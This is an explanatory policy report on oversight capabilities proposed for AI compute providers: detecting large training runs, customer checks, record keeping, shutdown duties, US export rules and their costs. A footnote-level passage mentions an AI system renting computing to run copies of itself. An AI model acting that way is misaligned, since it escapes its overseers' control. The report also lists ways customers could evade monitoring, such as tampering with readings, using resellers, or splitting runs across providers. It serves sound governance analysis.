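# Oversight capabilities proposed for AI compute providers: feasibility, cost and evasion

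## What can a compute provider see and control?

A compute provider runs data centers of AI chips, which it rents to customers or uses itself. Examples include Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud and CoreWeave, a newer company that specializes in AI chips. Training the most capable AI models takes tens of thousands of chips, and few companies have that many in one place. Researchers and lawmakers have therefore proposed that providers help oversee AI, somewhat as banks must check who their customers are and report suspicious transfers. Under these proposals, a provider would be able to identify a large training run, keep records of customers and their usage, certify how much computing a customer used, and suspend a run.

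Whether a provider could do any of this depends on which parts of a rented computer it still controls, and that varies a good deal with the type of rental.

### Renting a cluster

AI chips do huge numbers of simple calculations in parallel. Most of these chips are graphics processing units (GPUs) made by NVIDIA. A server, or node, holds several chips (eight in NVIDIA's DGX H100), and a fast internal network joins many servers into a cluster.

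A developer who wants to train a model opens an account, chooses the type and number of servers, and either rents them on demand, billed by the second or hour, or reserves them for days or months. The provider's management software assigns the machines and records which customer has each one. The developer then copies in the data and training program and starts the run, which may last months. Customers on this scale normally don't share their machines with other customers.

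*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) defines compute providers broadly enough to include companies such as Meta that keep most of their chips for their own use. The definition excludes services that only sell access to finished models.

### What the chips do during training

An AI model's behavior depends on its weights, a set of numbers that in large models runs to hundreds of billions or more. Training is the computation that changes those weights, and it repeats the same cycle at every step.

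The chips first run a forward pass, feeding a batch of examples, such as passages of text, through the model's layers. Each layer multiplies its input by its weights and passes the result on. The model then produces a prediction, such as a probability for every possible next word, and the program scores how wrong it was. In the backward pass, the chips work through the layers in reverse and calculate each weight's gradient, the slope that shows how much the error would change if that weight moved slightly.

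Many groups of chips hold copies of the same model and work on different examples, so they arrive at different gradients. They exchange these over the network and take the average, and each group then updates its weights:

new weight = old weight − (step size × average gradient)

The copies are now identical again, and the next step begins. A model too large for one chip is split across several, so intermediate results also cross the network during both passes. Every so often the program saves a checkpoint, a copy of the partly trained model from which training can resume.

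Inference means running a model to get outputs without changing its weights, which requires only the forward pass. A chatbot typically performs one pass for each token (a word or part of a word) it writes. Separate copies of the model don't exchange updates, and the load rises and falls with the number of users. Inference and training clusters also look different from the outside, according to *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024), because an inference cluster needs constant internet traffic to serve its customers, while a training cluster usually reads data stored on site.

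Training and inference are not always cleanly separated, because a single run can alternate between them. In reinforcement learning, now a large part of how companies train models, the model generates many attempts at a task, which is inference, and the program then scores the attempts and uses them to update the weights.

### Counting operations

The usual unit for the size of a training run is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. A compute total is the number of FLOP that one training run or one customer uses over a stated period. A compute threshold is a total, such as 10^26 FLOP, above which a rule applies.

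A developer can estimate the total from the model. The forward pass takes about two FLOP per weight for each token, one multiplication and one addition, and the backward pass takes about twice as much. For a model with N weights, trained on D tokens, this gives

training total ≈ 6 × N × D

so a model with a trillion weights reaches 10^26 FLOP after about 17 trillion tokens. (Many models use only part of their weights on any one token, and then only that part counts.) Inference costs about 2 × N per token. A service that runs the same model for the public would get to 10^26 FLOP after 50 trillion tokens without training anything, so a large total is no proof of training.

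The provider knows neither N nor D. It can come at the number from the other side:

compute total ≈ number of chips × peak speed × seconds × utilization

where utilization is the share of its peak speed that a chip actually achieves. Heim and colleagues put 10^26 FLOP at around 60,000 of NVIDIA's H100 chips running for 90 days at 34 percent utilization. That looks high. The standard server version of the H100 peaks at nearly 10^15 FLOP per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, and at that speed about 38,000 chips would do. On either figure, very few customers rent enough hardware to matter.

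### Four levels of information

Between October 2023 and February 2024, Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial providers, large and small, and read providers' privacy policies. They sorted what a provider might know about a customer's computing into four levels, leaving aside names, addresses and payment details.

| Level | Examples | Do providers collect it? | Their own reason |
|---|---|---|---|
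| Hardware ordered and hours used | Type and number of chips, network setup, time in use | Yes | Setting up machines, billing |
| Cluster readings | Power draw, traffic between servers | Yes | Monitoring health, maintenance |
| Readings from each machine | How busy a chip's cores and memory are | Some do | Finding faults, improving performance |
| Code, data and settings | Training program, data set, model design | No | None: providers keep out by design |

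Billing records alone show the most computing a customer could have put into a training run, which is the total they rented. They also hint at what the computing is for, since a customer who orders tens of thousands of chips connected by a high-speed network is much more likely to be planning a large training run than one who orders the same chips in scattered small lots. But a provider cannot tell from the records whether the customer did one long training run, did ten short ones, or ran a busy chatbot.

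Cluster readings add information about what happened during those hours. Power draw rises when chips are working, and traffic between servers indicates which servers are working on the same job. Heim and colleagues expected large training runs to be recognizable by their fairly constant chip activity, regular communication patterns and little contact with the internet.

Readings from individual machines are more detailed still. Chips contain counters that record activity in their cores and memory, and some counters break operations down by numerical precision, which comes close to measuring FLOP directly. Heim and colleagues call it unusual to measure a single customer this closely, and they want any provider that does so to state it explicitly in its terms of service. The most informative reading would be whether the weights in memory are changing, because inference does not change them.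 Heim and colleagues judged in 2024 that no provider could observe this.

Providers do not normally look at the fourth level unless the customer agrees, the health of the cluster requires it or the law compels them. Some have gone further and built machines that their own staff cannot access. AWS says its current servers have no mechanism for any person or system to log in to them or read the memory of a customer's machine. It maintains them through a limited set of logged commands, none of which reaches customer data. As a result, when a subtle fault appears, its engineers sometimes cannot examine it in place and have to reproduce it with the customer on separate test hardware. AWS (2026) has also written the restriction into its service terms, and it applies the same design to AI chips. A rule requiring such a provider to inspect training code would conflict with both its server design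 and its contracts.

The 2024 paper is inconsistent about the third level. One table lists chip utilization as something providers already collect widely, another lists readings of this kind as collected by only some providers, and a note adds that they are hard to get when a customer rents a whole machine. Providers' current documentation explains much of the discrepancy, since it shows that access to these readings depends on who runs the driver.

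### Who runs the driver

A driver is the software an operating system uses to communicate with a chip. The usual tools for measuring how busy a GPU is depend on the driver, so whoever controls it has first access to those measurements.

In a managed service, the provider largely controls the system software. CoreWeave maintains the operating system image and the GPU and network drivers on its managed servers, while the customer is responsible for the jobs and data. Customers can choose among supported driver versions, but if they alter the components that CoreWeave manages, its automation reverses the changes. CoreWeave also installs NVIDIA's monitoring tool on all of these servers and collects chip readings by default to find failures and wasted power. Google Cloud's managed service for running jobs across many machines is similar. When chip readings are turned on, Google supplies the driver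 and sends the readings to its own monitoring system, and they are on by default for newer clusters. Such a provider more or less has the first three levels already, for ordinary commercial reasons.

In a virtual machine, a thin layer of the provider's software, called the hypervisor, presents the customer with what looks like a separate computer, and the customer chooses its operating system. The hypervisor is mostly not involved in GPU work, so it does not observe everything the GPU does. According to NVIDIA, the driver runs inside the customer's virtual machine and has direct access to the chip for work where speed matters.

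On AWS, the customer either downloads the NVIDIA driver or picks a ready-made system image that includes it (AWS, *NVIDIA drivers for your Amazon EC2 instance*). Readings such as GPU utilization, power draw and memory use come from an agent, a small reporting program that the customer sets up inside the machine (AWS, *Collect NVIDIA GPU metrics*). Other companies work similarly. DigitalOcean offers the readings as an option when the customer creates the machine (DigitalOcean, *How to Enable GPU Metrics on GPU Droplets with DCGM*), and Oracle provides them only for machines with a monitoring plugin switched on (Oracle, *High Performance Computing Metrics*).

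A provider of virtual machines may have no chip utilization data for a customer who hasn't asked for it to be collected. The provider could require customers to run the agent that collects this data. That would cost little, but the readings would come from a system the customer controls, so a customer with something to hide could tamper with them.

### Renting the whole machine

The third arrangement, called bare metal, gives the customer an entire physical server. AWS customers who rent one can run their own hypervisor or none. Providers have the least access here to readings that need the driver. Heim and colleagues list core utilization and the precision counters as difficult to collect on bare metal.

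When a customer rents a whole machine, the provider can still monitor and control it through the management controller, a small separate computer on the main board that works whatever operating system the customer installs. Engineers call readings taken this way out-of-band. NVIDIA now publishes the NCX Infra Controller, software for companies that rent out whole machines. Its design principles include that "the machine is untrustworthy" and that all monitoring must be out-of-band. The software blocks the customer from reaching the management controller but lets the provider turn the power on and off, reset the server and isolate its network connections. AWS's *Passive communications design* describes a similar arrangement on AWS's own hardware, in which a separate controller starts, stops and resets a bare-metal server over a private connection.

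On NVIDIA's B200 servers, the controller also reports each GPU's current power draw, cumulative energy use and temperature, and accepts commands to lower a GPU's power limit, according to NVIDIA's *Redfish API*. For the GB200, NVIDIA also lists voltage and the power draw of the GPU's memory, but cautions that the available readings change with hardware and firmware. Power is a less precise measure of computation than a count of operations, because it does not rise in proportion to the work done, and estimating FLOP from it requires calibration for each type of chip. However, the provider can read the power draw of every chip without the customer's cooperation.

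A provider also keeps control of the network. CoreWeave owns and runs the switches that connect its servers, and according to its *Node lifecycle*, it monitors that network for faults even for servers outside its managed services. Under any of the three arrangements, whoever runs the switches can measure how much traffic passes through them, but that doesn't mean they can read it.

The three categories overlap in practice. CoreWeave's managed service runs on bare metal, according to its *More visibility, fewer issues*, so a provider can have access to the driver even without a hypervisor. Whether it does in a particular rental depends on who maintains the software on the machine. Whoever maintains the software, a provider that owns the building can always close an account or cut the power.

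All of this assumes that the provider and customer are separate companies. Some AI developers own their machines and so also act as the operator, the party that controls the hardware and system software. Such a developer can inspect all four levels of information, down to the code, but no independent company can check what it reports. Heim and colleagues warn that the developing and providing sides of such a company may have reason to collude, and suggest whistleblower schemes or direct inspections by a regulator instead.

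## Which capabilities have been proposed?

In 1994, as telephone carriers were moving to digital networks that were harder to tap, Congress passed the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA). The law required carriers to be able to isolate one customer's calls and pass them to the police whenever a court ordered a wiretap. This kind of rule is a capability mandate, which requires a company to be able to do something on lawful demand, whether or not anyone ever demands it.

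Few proposals for compute providers are capability mandates in this strict sense. Most combine a required ability with ordinary duties, such as checking a passport or filing a report.

### Customer checks

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes that providers adopt the know-your-customer checks that banks use. At the time, US cloud companies did not have to verify a customer's identity before renting out advanced AI chips. Export controls stopped Chinese companies from buying those chips but not from renting them.

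Under the scheme, a provider would add up each customer's computing from the chip-hours it already bills. Once a customer passed a compute threshold, the provider would have to verify the customer's identity, keep records, look for signs of fraud, and report anyone who matched a profile the government had marked as high-risk. The government could also tell the provider to refuse service. In a footnote, Egan and Heim consider an AI system that rents computing to run copies of itself, and suggest that providers make sure they are dealing with a legitimate legal entity.

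All this would need little new equipment. But Egan and Heim meant to cover only model development, and billing records don't show whether a customer is developing a model or running a busy chatbot.

They also argued against simply banning Chinese companies from US clouds, as a bill introduced in Congress in July 2023 would have done. A cloud provider can see how much computing a customer uses and end the rental at any moment, whereas a chip seller cannot take back an exported chip or control its use. They thought a ban would make US providers lose business while China built its own capacity or found access elsewhere. The US government has since moved some way toward such a ban with its November 2026 rule.

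### Four roles for a provider

In 2024 Heim and colleagues proposed four roles for compute providers. As securers, they would protect models and data from theft and AI services from attack. As record keepers, they would collect and store high-level information about who used how much computing. As verifiers, they would check customers' identities and certain facts about their work, such as whether a training run had crossed a threshold. As enforcers, they would restrict computing for customers who broke the rules, for instance by training without a required license.

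In Heim and colleagues' scheme, verification covers two capabilities, identifying a large training run and certifying how much computing it used. Security is separate, since a provider can protect a model well without knowing how its owner trained it. The scheme also separates reporting from record keeping. A provider could keep records for years and hand them over only when a law required it, which is close to how CALEA works.

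Companies already do this kind of work for governments. Airlines keep passenger records, check identities and refuse boarding, and cloud companies have to report child sexual abuse material. The comparison is weakest for verification, because an airline can look at a passport, whereas a provider has to infer a training run from signals such as power draw and network traffic. Heim and colleagues called this technically feasible, meaning that providers probably had enough data to develop the necessary techniques. They thought providers would need access to the customer's code and data to verify finer details, such as what data a customer trained on or whether it ran a particular safety test.

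They also thought that developers could move to countries with looser rules, and that foreign customers, including governments, might hesitate to rent from a US company that reports on its users. Within the US, they wanted the same duties to apply to companies that use their own chips, so that no developer could avoid those duties by calling its usage internal.

### Monitoring under an international agreement

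These schemes assume a government that can punish a provider for lying. Rival states do not have that power over each other. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) therefore examines how the US and China could each check that the other was not secretly conducting a large training run.

In one approach, the data center records every job its chips run. Inspectors confirm some of the entries, perhaps by re-running parts of a job in another data center that both sides trust. The operator must then show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run. Another approach limits how much data can pass between small groups of chips, which would greatly slow training across groups but still let the chips answer text queries. Scher and Thiergart judged that most of the mechanisms they surveyed needed years of development, although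 physical inspections could often substitute for them.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty. Its writers work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which holds that AI far more capable than people would probably cause human extinction if anyone built it with today's methods, so the limits they propose are strict. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a hundredth of the 10^26 that US rules have used, and require approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. The ban would have covered the training of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

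Before a run in the middle band could begin, the developer's country would have to submit all the training code and data, and an estimate of total FLOP. US and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. A new international body could then ask for checkpoints during the run, and order a pause if the model showed worrying abilities.

The treaty would also require countries to put every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s in a declared facility that inspectors can visit. Each country would have 120 days to register the location, type, number and connections of the chips in these clusters, and would have to update the register at least every 90 days. Scher and colleagues chose 16 because that many H100s, at a realistic but optimistic efficiency, would need about a week to reach the lower limit of 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach the upper limit of 10^24. Someone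 with a small unregistered cluster could therefore break the lower limit fairly easily, but not the upper one.

Under the treaty, a provider would no longer be the trusted intermediary that Heim and colleagues described, reporting on its customers, because inspectors would check the provider too. Inspectors would also see code and data, which providers such as AWS have designed their systems to hide from their own staff, although this material would come from the developer. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that inspections could leak secrets, that governments could abuse the new powers, and that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

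### Executive Order 14110 and the proposed cloud rule

US law has required much less. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, directed the Commerce Department to collect reports from developers training models with more than 10^26 operations, and from anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster. Cluster owners had to report where each cluster was and how much computing power it had.

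Until Commerce wrote its own definition, the order covered a cluster if its machines were in a single data center, had network connections of over 100 gigabits per second, and could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second for AI training. Reaching that speed takes about 100,000 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic. The order did not specify a numerical precision, and in 8-bit arithmetic, where the H100 is twice as fast, about 50,000 would be enough.

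Under the two thresholds, a cluster could host a reportable training run without being reportable itself, since about 38,000 H100s are enough for 10^26 operations in 90 days. The government would then depend on the developer to disclose the run. In September 2024 Commerce proposed requiring quarterly reports and raising the network threshold to 300 gigabits per second, but left the 10^20 threshold unchanged. Under either version, a cluster's owner had to disclose its existence but did not have to be able to detect or stop anything running on it.

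A second Commerce proposal, published in January 2024, applied directly to companies that rent out computing. It drew partly on Executive Order 14110 and partly on an order President Trump signed in January 2021 to stop foreign hackers from using US servers anonymously. Each provider would have had to run a customer identification program, collecting foreign customers' names, addresses, payment details and internet addresses, and identifying the people who ultimately owned the account. Providers would have had to keep these records for at least two years after the account closed, and their foreign resellers would have had to do the same. The checks covered only foreign customers, but providers would have had to ask every customer to find out who was foreign.

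The proposal also required providers to report within 15 days when they knew that a foreign customer's rental could result in a large AI model useful for cyberattacks. In practice providers would have relied on what the customer told them or on how much hardware it ordered. Commerce could also have ordered providers to close or restrict accounts held by particular foreign persons or in particular foreign places.

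Commerce had not finalized either proposal when President Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110, which had called for the training reports, on January 20, 2025. It does not seem to have finalized either since. The rescission did not cover the 2021 order, so the customer checks still had a legal basis.

### California's shutdown requirement

The proposal most like CALEA was a section of California's Senate Bill 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024. The bill mainly regulated developers, but this section dealt with operators of computing clusters. It defined a cluster using the federal figures of 100 gigabits per second and 10^20 operations per second, but dropped the condition that the machines be in one data center.

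The duties began when a customer used enough computing to train a covered model, which for a new model meant more than 10^26 operations and a cost of over $100 million. An operator could work this out from the hardware ordered, without knowing what the customer was doing with it. The operator then had to obtain the customer's identity, business purpose and means of payment, and assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model. It had to check this information again each time the customer returned for computing on that scale. It also had to record the IP addresses the customer connected from, with dates and times. The operator had to keep records of all these steps for seven years, and the state attorney general could request them.

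Finally, the operator had to be able to promptly shut down all the resources a customer was using to train or run models. The section on operators required this ability but did not specify when to use it, much as CALEA required carriers to be ready for wiretaps in case courts ordered them.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting mainly that a model's size and cost were poor measures of its danger. A successor, Senate Bill 53, became law a year later. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents but imposes no duties on cluster operators.

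### The remote-access rule of November 2026

The strongest US rule now in force concerns who the customer is. It comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that administers export controls. BIS had advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that those controls did not cover providing computing power over the cloud, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore rent chips in Malaysia that it was not allowed to import.

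In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security revised its policy on exporting certain chips to China. One condition of the revision, published in the Federal Register as *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), is that recipients must use "rigorous" know-your-customer procedures to prevent unauthorized parties from using the chips remotely.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on November 19, went much further. It uses the term "super intelligence" for AI throughout, following a presidential order that replaced the older term. The bureau issued the rule, but the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

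The rule regulates the rental indirectly. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips needs a license if they know the chips will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing power to certain companies. These are companies headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, and companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those places, such as the Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company.

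"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP), as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. For the H100 that gives

989 × 16 ≈ 15,800

so the threshold is about 760 H100s, or a little over four racks of NVIDIA's newer GB200. This is less than a hundredth of the capacity in Executive Order 14110's cluster definition. At 40 percent utilization, 760 H100s would take more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations.

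The limit applies to a single data center or to several that are networked to share resources and work as one. The rule's introduction refers to access for "an entity", while Morrison Foerster write of "companies", so a cautious provider would count all its customers from the listed countries together.

If a data center starts providing significant computing to Chinese companies after acquiring its chips, its owner or operator needs a license at that point. Owners and operators already doing so when BIS published the rule have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a license if they want to continue. BIS will decide applications case by case.

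To comply, a data center operator has to know where each large customer and its ultimate parent are headquartered. This includes customers who buy through a reseller, since the rule covers indirect access. Not knowing is a weak defense, because "knowledge" under US export law includes being aware that something is highly probable, and officials can infer that awareness from willful avoidance of the facts. The Bureau of Industry and Security also expects operators to check for any direct or indirect Chinese ownership or control. This check is broader than the headquarters test, so an operator might find a large Chinese shareholder in a company that needs no license.

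The data center must also know how much capacity these customers can use across all linked sites. It can get this from its own records of hardware ordered, without measuring what the chips are doing. Both training and inference count, but commercial recommender systems, such as the software that picks products for an online shop, need no license. A provider that relies on this exception has to know what its customer is running, which billing records don't show.

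*US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes the rule as covering data centers anywhere, but its own summary refers to overseas data centers, and in export law an in-country transfer is one within a foreign country. This license requirement therefore does not seem to cover a Chinese company that rents chips located in the United States, even though a US provider has the same information about its customers as a foreign one.

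The same rule requires licenses for exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk that the chips will be passed on. Companies headquartered in the US are exempt if they meet reporting requirements, which Stan describes as monthly reports. *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* (Morales, 2026) reports that NVIDIA has told its customers they could face lawsuits for serving Chinese clients. BIS is accepting comments until January 19, 2027, and Morrison Foerster notes that companies may want to contest the threshold and how linked sites are added up.

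### Congress and other countries

Congress has considered giving BIS firmer authority. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026, would add remote access to the export-control statute, so BIS could regulate the rental of computing without tying its rules to the movement of chips. The act would not by itself require providers to build any particular capability. The Chip Security Act, introduced in 2025, would require exported chips to have a way of verifying their location. Morales also mentions a bill that was pending in the Senate in mid-November 2026.

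The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting that threshold or learning that it will. A company that only rents out the chips has no duty under the Act to detect or report the run. The EU's NIS2 directive applies to cloud and data center companies, but it concerns cybersecurity and the reporting of serious incidents, which belong to the securer's role in Heim and colleagues' scheme. British cybersecurity regulations have covered cloud services since 2018, and a government bill of November 2025 proposed adding large data centers.

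China's Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to keep network logs for at least six months and to verify users' real identities for services such as internet access. Parts of this resemble the record keeping proposed in the US, but the law applies to networks generally and sets no threshold for AI training.

In the table below, "certifying computing" means producing a total that an outside party can check, so a provider's own estimate from its bills does not count.

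| Proposal | Identify large training runs | Keep records of customers and usage | Certify computing used | Suspend a run or customer | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egan and Heim | Only by total computing rented | Yes | No | Refuse service to customers of concern | Proposed |
| Heim and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Proposed |
| Scher and Thiergart | Yes, under inspection | Registry of jobs | Yes | Not covered | Proposed |
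| Scher and colleagues | Yes, with approval in advance | Register of chips, reports on runs | Yes, through inspectors | Pause on order | Proposed |
| Executive Order 14110 | Reports from developers, and on foreign customers | Location and capacity of clusters | No | No | Rescinded, January 2025 |
| Commerce cloud rule, January 2024 | Foreign customers only | Foreign customers only | No | Close or restrict accounts on order | Proposed, apparently never finalized |
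| California SB 1047 | Assess the customer's intent | Yes, for seven years | No | Full shutdown | Vetoed, September 2024 |
| BIS chip export policy for China, January 2026 | No | Customer checks by the recipient | No | Block unauthorized remote users | Enacted |
| BIS remote-access rule, November 2026 | No, except to claim the recommender exemption | Headquarters, ownership and capacity | No | No technical requirement, but unlicensed service must end | Enacted |

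## What records can providers keep on customers?

Most of these proposals depend on the provider knowing who its customer is. Providers already collect some customer information so that they can get paid. In 2021 the US Department of Commerce asked the industry what it collected before opening an account. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) summarizes the replies, which described no uniform set of data, though most providers asked for an email address and a means of payment. Those details are enough for billing but don't establish who owns the customer.

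### Checking a large customer

Egan and Heim describe how a know-your-customer check on a large rental might work. It would normally begin before the customer uses any chips, because the provider learns of the order early and has someone to question. An order worth tens of millions of dollars usually goes through a sales team, and large numbers of AI chips have been scarce enough that customers have to ask for them in advance.

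The provider asks for the company's name, proof of incorporation, registered address, tax number and governing documents, and the names of its directors and senior managers. It also asks who the beneficial owners are, meaning the people who ultimately control the company or own a large part of it. US rules have generally defined these as anyone with substantial control or at least 25 percent ownership. For each of them, the provider records full name, aliases, date and place of birth, nationality, home address and government ID number. It checks the answers against US and foreign company registries, and against government lists of sanctioned people and of companies barred from buying certain US technology without a license.

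Ownership is the hardest part to establish. If five investors each own 20 percent of a company, all of them fall below the 25 percent threshold. Export law uses a different test, based on where the company's ultimate parent, the company at the top of the ownership chain, has its headquarters. In May 2026 BIS reaffirmed that exporting advanced chips to a company with a Chinese ultimate parent requires a license, even if the company is outside China, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*. The November 2026 rule applies the same test to large rentals. To meet both standards, a provider would have to list individual owners and trace the parent companies to the top.

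Egan and Heim hoped a new federal registry would help, because from January 2024 companies registered in the US would have to tell the Treasury who controlled them. In March 2025, however, the Treasury exempted companies formed in the US.

The customer then explains in general terms what the computing is for and names any company it will sublet to. The provider can compare this explanation with the hardware ordered but can't easily confirm it. The provider would report some findings to the government, such as unclear funding, strong ties to a country of concern, or a request for much more computing than today's leading models need.

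The check continues during the rental. Egan and Heim suggest warnings when the customer's chip-hours reach 50 and 80 percent of the threshold. A customer who reached the threshold without completing the check would lose access.

A customer running 38,000 H100s would reach a threshold of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, after about 82 million chip-hours. The warnings would come at 41 million and 66 million chip-hours, with the second on day 72, 18 days before the threshold. A customer with 100,000 chips would reach the threshold about a week after the second warning. Banks take 31 to 210 days to review a customer, according to a 2022 survey cited by the Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), a trade group of web hosts, cloud companies and domain registrars. If providers take nearly as long, one that waited for the second warning would often have to cut off an honest customer in the middle of a run.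 Providers therefore have to start the check when a customer places an order, and the warnings are mainly useful for customers who outgrow what they first asked for.

Egan and Heim think most customers will either stay far below the threshold or plan from the start to pass it. They also note that a developer's total compute use includes experiments and failed attempts, and can be two to four times what the final training run uses. Some customers would therefore set off a warning even though none of their runs came close to the threshold.

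### What billing leaves out

Providers can already tell from billing records how much computing each account rented. The main information missing is who is behind the account and what the same customer rents from other providers.

| Record | Do providers have it already? | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Type and number of chips, hours rented | Yes, for billing | Providers use different product names and units |
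| Network connecting the chips | Yes, from the order | Suggests a purpose but doesn't confirm it |
| Account holder and means of payment | Yes | The holder may be a reseller or a shell company |
| Beneficial owners | Rarely | Few providers ask, and customers regard the answer as sensitive |
| Customers of a reseller | Often not | Resellers guard their customer lists |
| Computing rented from other providers | No | Competitors don't pool their records |

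No common rule sets how long providers must keep all these records. Commerce's January 2024 proposal set a two-year minimum for identity records but not for chip-hours. A provider could have complied with the retention rule while deleting its record of how much computing a customer used, although companies keep invoices for other reasons. Two years may also be too short, since a developer can keep using a model long after closing the account it used to train it.

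The proposal also left each provider to design its own record-keeping system. An investigator with files from three providers would have to work out which chips each product contained, and how many, before adding anything up. A short common record would fix most of this. It could list the customer's legal name and tax number, the chip model, the number of chips, and the start and end times.

Matching one customer across providers is harder, because competitors who exchange customer information may break antitrust law. Egan and Heim note that US regulators have said properly designed sharing of cyber threat information is unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, and they ask for similar guidance on compute. They also suggest private set intersection, which lets two companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the rest of their lists to each other. In one version, each company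 scrambles its list with a secret key and sends it to the other, which scrambles it again with its own key. The order of scrambling doesn't affect the result, so a customer on both lists has the same final code on each.

The method works only if both providers recorded the same identifier. Two subsidiaries with different tax numbers would not match unless the providers had also recorded the subsidiaries' common parent, so matching them depends on the ownership check. Combined records also might not reveal a training run that a customer has divided among providers.

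### The cost of checking everyone

Commerce estimated that its January 2024 proposal would cost the industry between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year, with one-time costs spread over ten years. The range is so wide largely because Commerce didn't know how many companies resell cloud computing. The low estimate counts 25 providers and no US resellers. The high estimate adds all 1,812 US telecommunications resellers, although Commerce thought most of them would probably not be affected.

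| Annual cost to the industry | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Checking new customers | $77,880 | $71.5 million |
| Updating the identification program | $97,440 | $72.8 million |
| Handling reports on resellers and AI training | $25,525 | $15.2 million |
| Everything else | About $70,000 | About $12 million |
| Total | $270,672 | $171.7 million |

The Bureau of Industry and Security assumed that each check would take an employee 20 minutes, at a cost of about $39. The low figure for checking is for 20 firms with 100 new accounts each, since Commerce expected some providers to have suitable procedures already. The high figure is for 1,837 firms with 1,000 each. Updating the program costs about as much as the checks, and a firm has to pay for it no matter how few customers it has.

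The Internet Infrastructure Coalition called these figures far too low. It argued that the proposal's loose definitions could cover web hosting and even blogging platforms, and so vastly more accounts. In the 2022 survey, banks reported spending $500 to $4,500 on each customer review. One of the coalition's members estimated that a smaller company would need at least a year of engineering work and more than $1 million to set up a program, while Commerce had allowed about two weeks of a manager's time to design one.

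The coalition wanted Commerce to withdraw the rule, and its $1 million figure comes from a single unnamed member. The survey comes from Fenergo, which sells software for such reviews, and a bank's review of a corporate client is much more thorough than a small hosting account would need. Still, Commerce seems to have left out some costs. Many providers would have to rebuild their sign-up process and hire an outside company to verify documents, and 20 minutes per customer doesn't cover either.

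SIIA, a software industry association, also warned of higher costs, especially for small and medium-sized businesses.

### The cost of checking only the largest

If all 1,837 firms did 1,000 checks a year at the banks' prices, they would pay between $0.9 billion and $8.3 billion a year in total. A rule for very large customers would cost far less. At the same prices, a provider with 20 customers near 10^26 FLOP would pay at most $90,000 to review them all. If a chip-hour costs $2, each of those customers would pay about $164 million for computing, and a $4,500 review would add about 0.003 percent to that. The $1 million setup cost would be less than one percent of a single such rental, and providers too small to host one would not need the program.

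This is close to what Egan and Heim intended. They wanted the cost to fall only on companies that could afford it, because the broader banking system is expensive. They cite an estimate that US financial institutions spent $40.7 billion fighting financial crime in 2022.

However, a provider can't completely ignore its smaller accounts, because several of them may belong to one large customer. Egan and Heim suggest two tiers, with a light identity check for everyone and a full review above the threshold. The light check brings back some of the cost of checking every account, though 20 minutes per customer is a more realistic estimate for this check than for the full review.

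The November 2026 export rule falls between the two approaches. Its threshold of about 760 H100s is low, but a customer renting that many at $2 per chip-hour would spend about $13 million a year, so the provider could afford a full review. But a cautious provider also has to find out where its small customers are based, so that it can add up what all its Chinese customers rent.

The government also needs a budget for enforcement. The Commerce Department expected to spend $409,200 reviewing 500 notifications from providers, which would not pay for many investigations. The experience of banks suggests that enforcement matters. US regulators did not enforce the bank reporting rules between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply after the government fined the Bank of Boston $500,000 in 1985.

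### Shenzhen University and the Jakarta data center

In August 2024 Reuters reported that Shenzhen University had spent 200,000 yuan (about $28,000) on an AWS account with access to NVIDIA A100 and H100 chips, which US export controls barred companies from shipping to China without a license. The university bought the access through a Chinese intermediary, Yunda Technology, for an unspecified project. Reuters found the purchase among more than 50 tender documents in public Chinese databases. At least 11 Chinese organizations in those documents had sought restricted US technology or cloud services, and four of them named AWS as the provider, each through an intermediary.

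The rental appears to have been legal, since export controls did not yet cover remote access. AWS said that it complied with US law.

AWS's billing system would have recorded which chips the account used and for how long. But if the account was in the intermediary's name, AWS's records might not have mentioned the university. Journalists could identify the university because Chinese public institutions publish records of many of their purchases. A private company buying through the same intermediary would have left no such public record.

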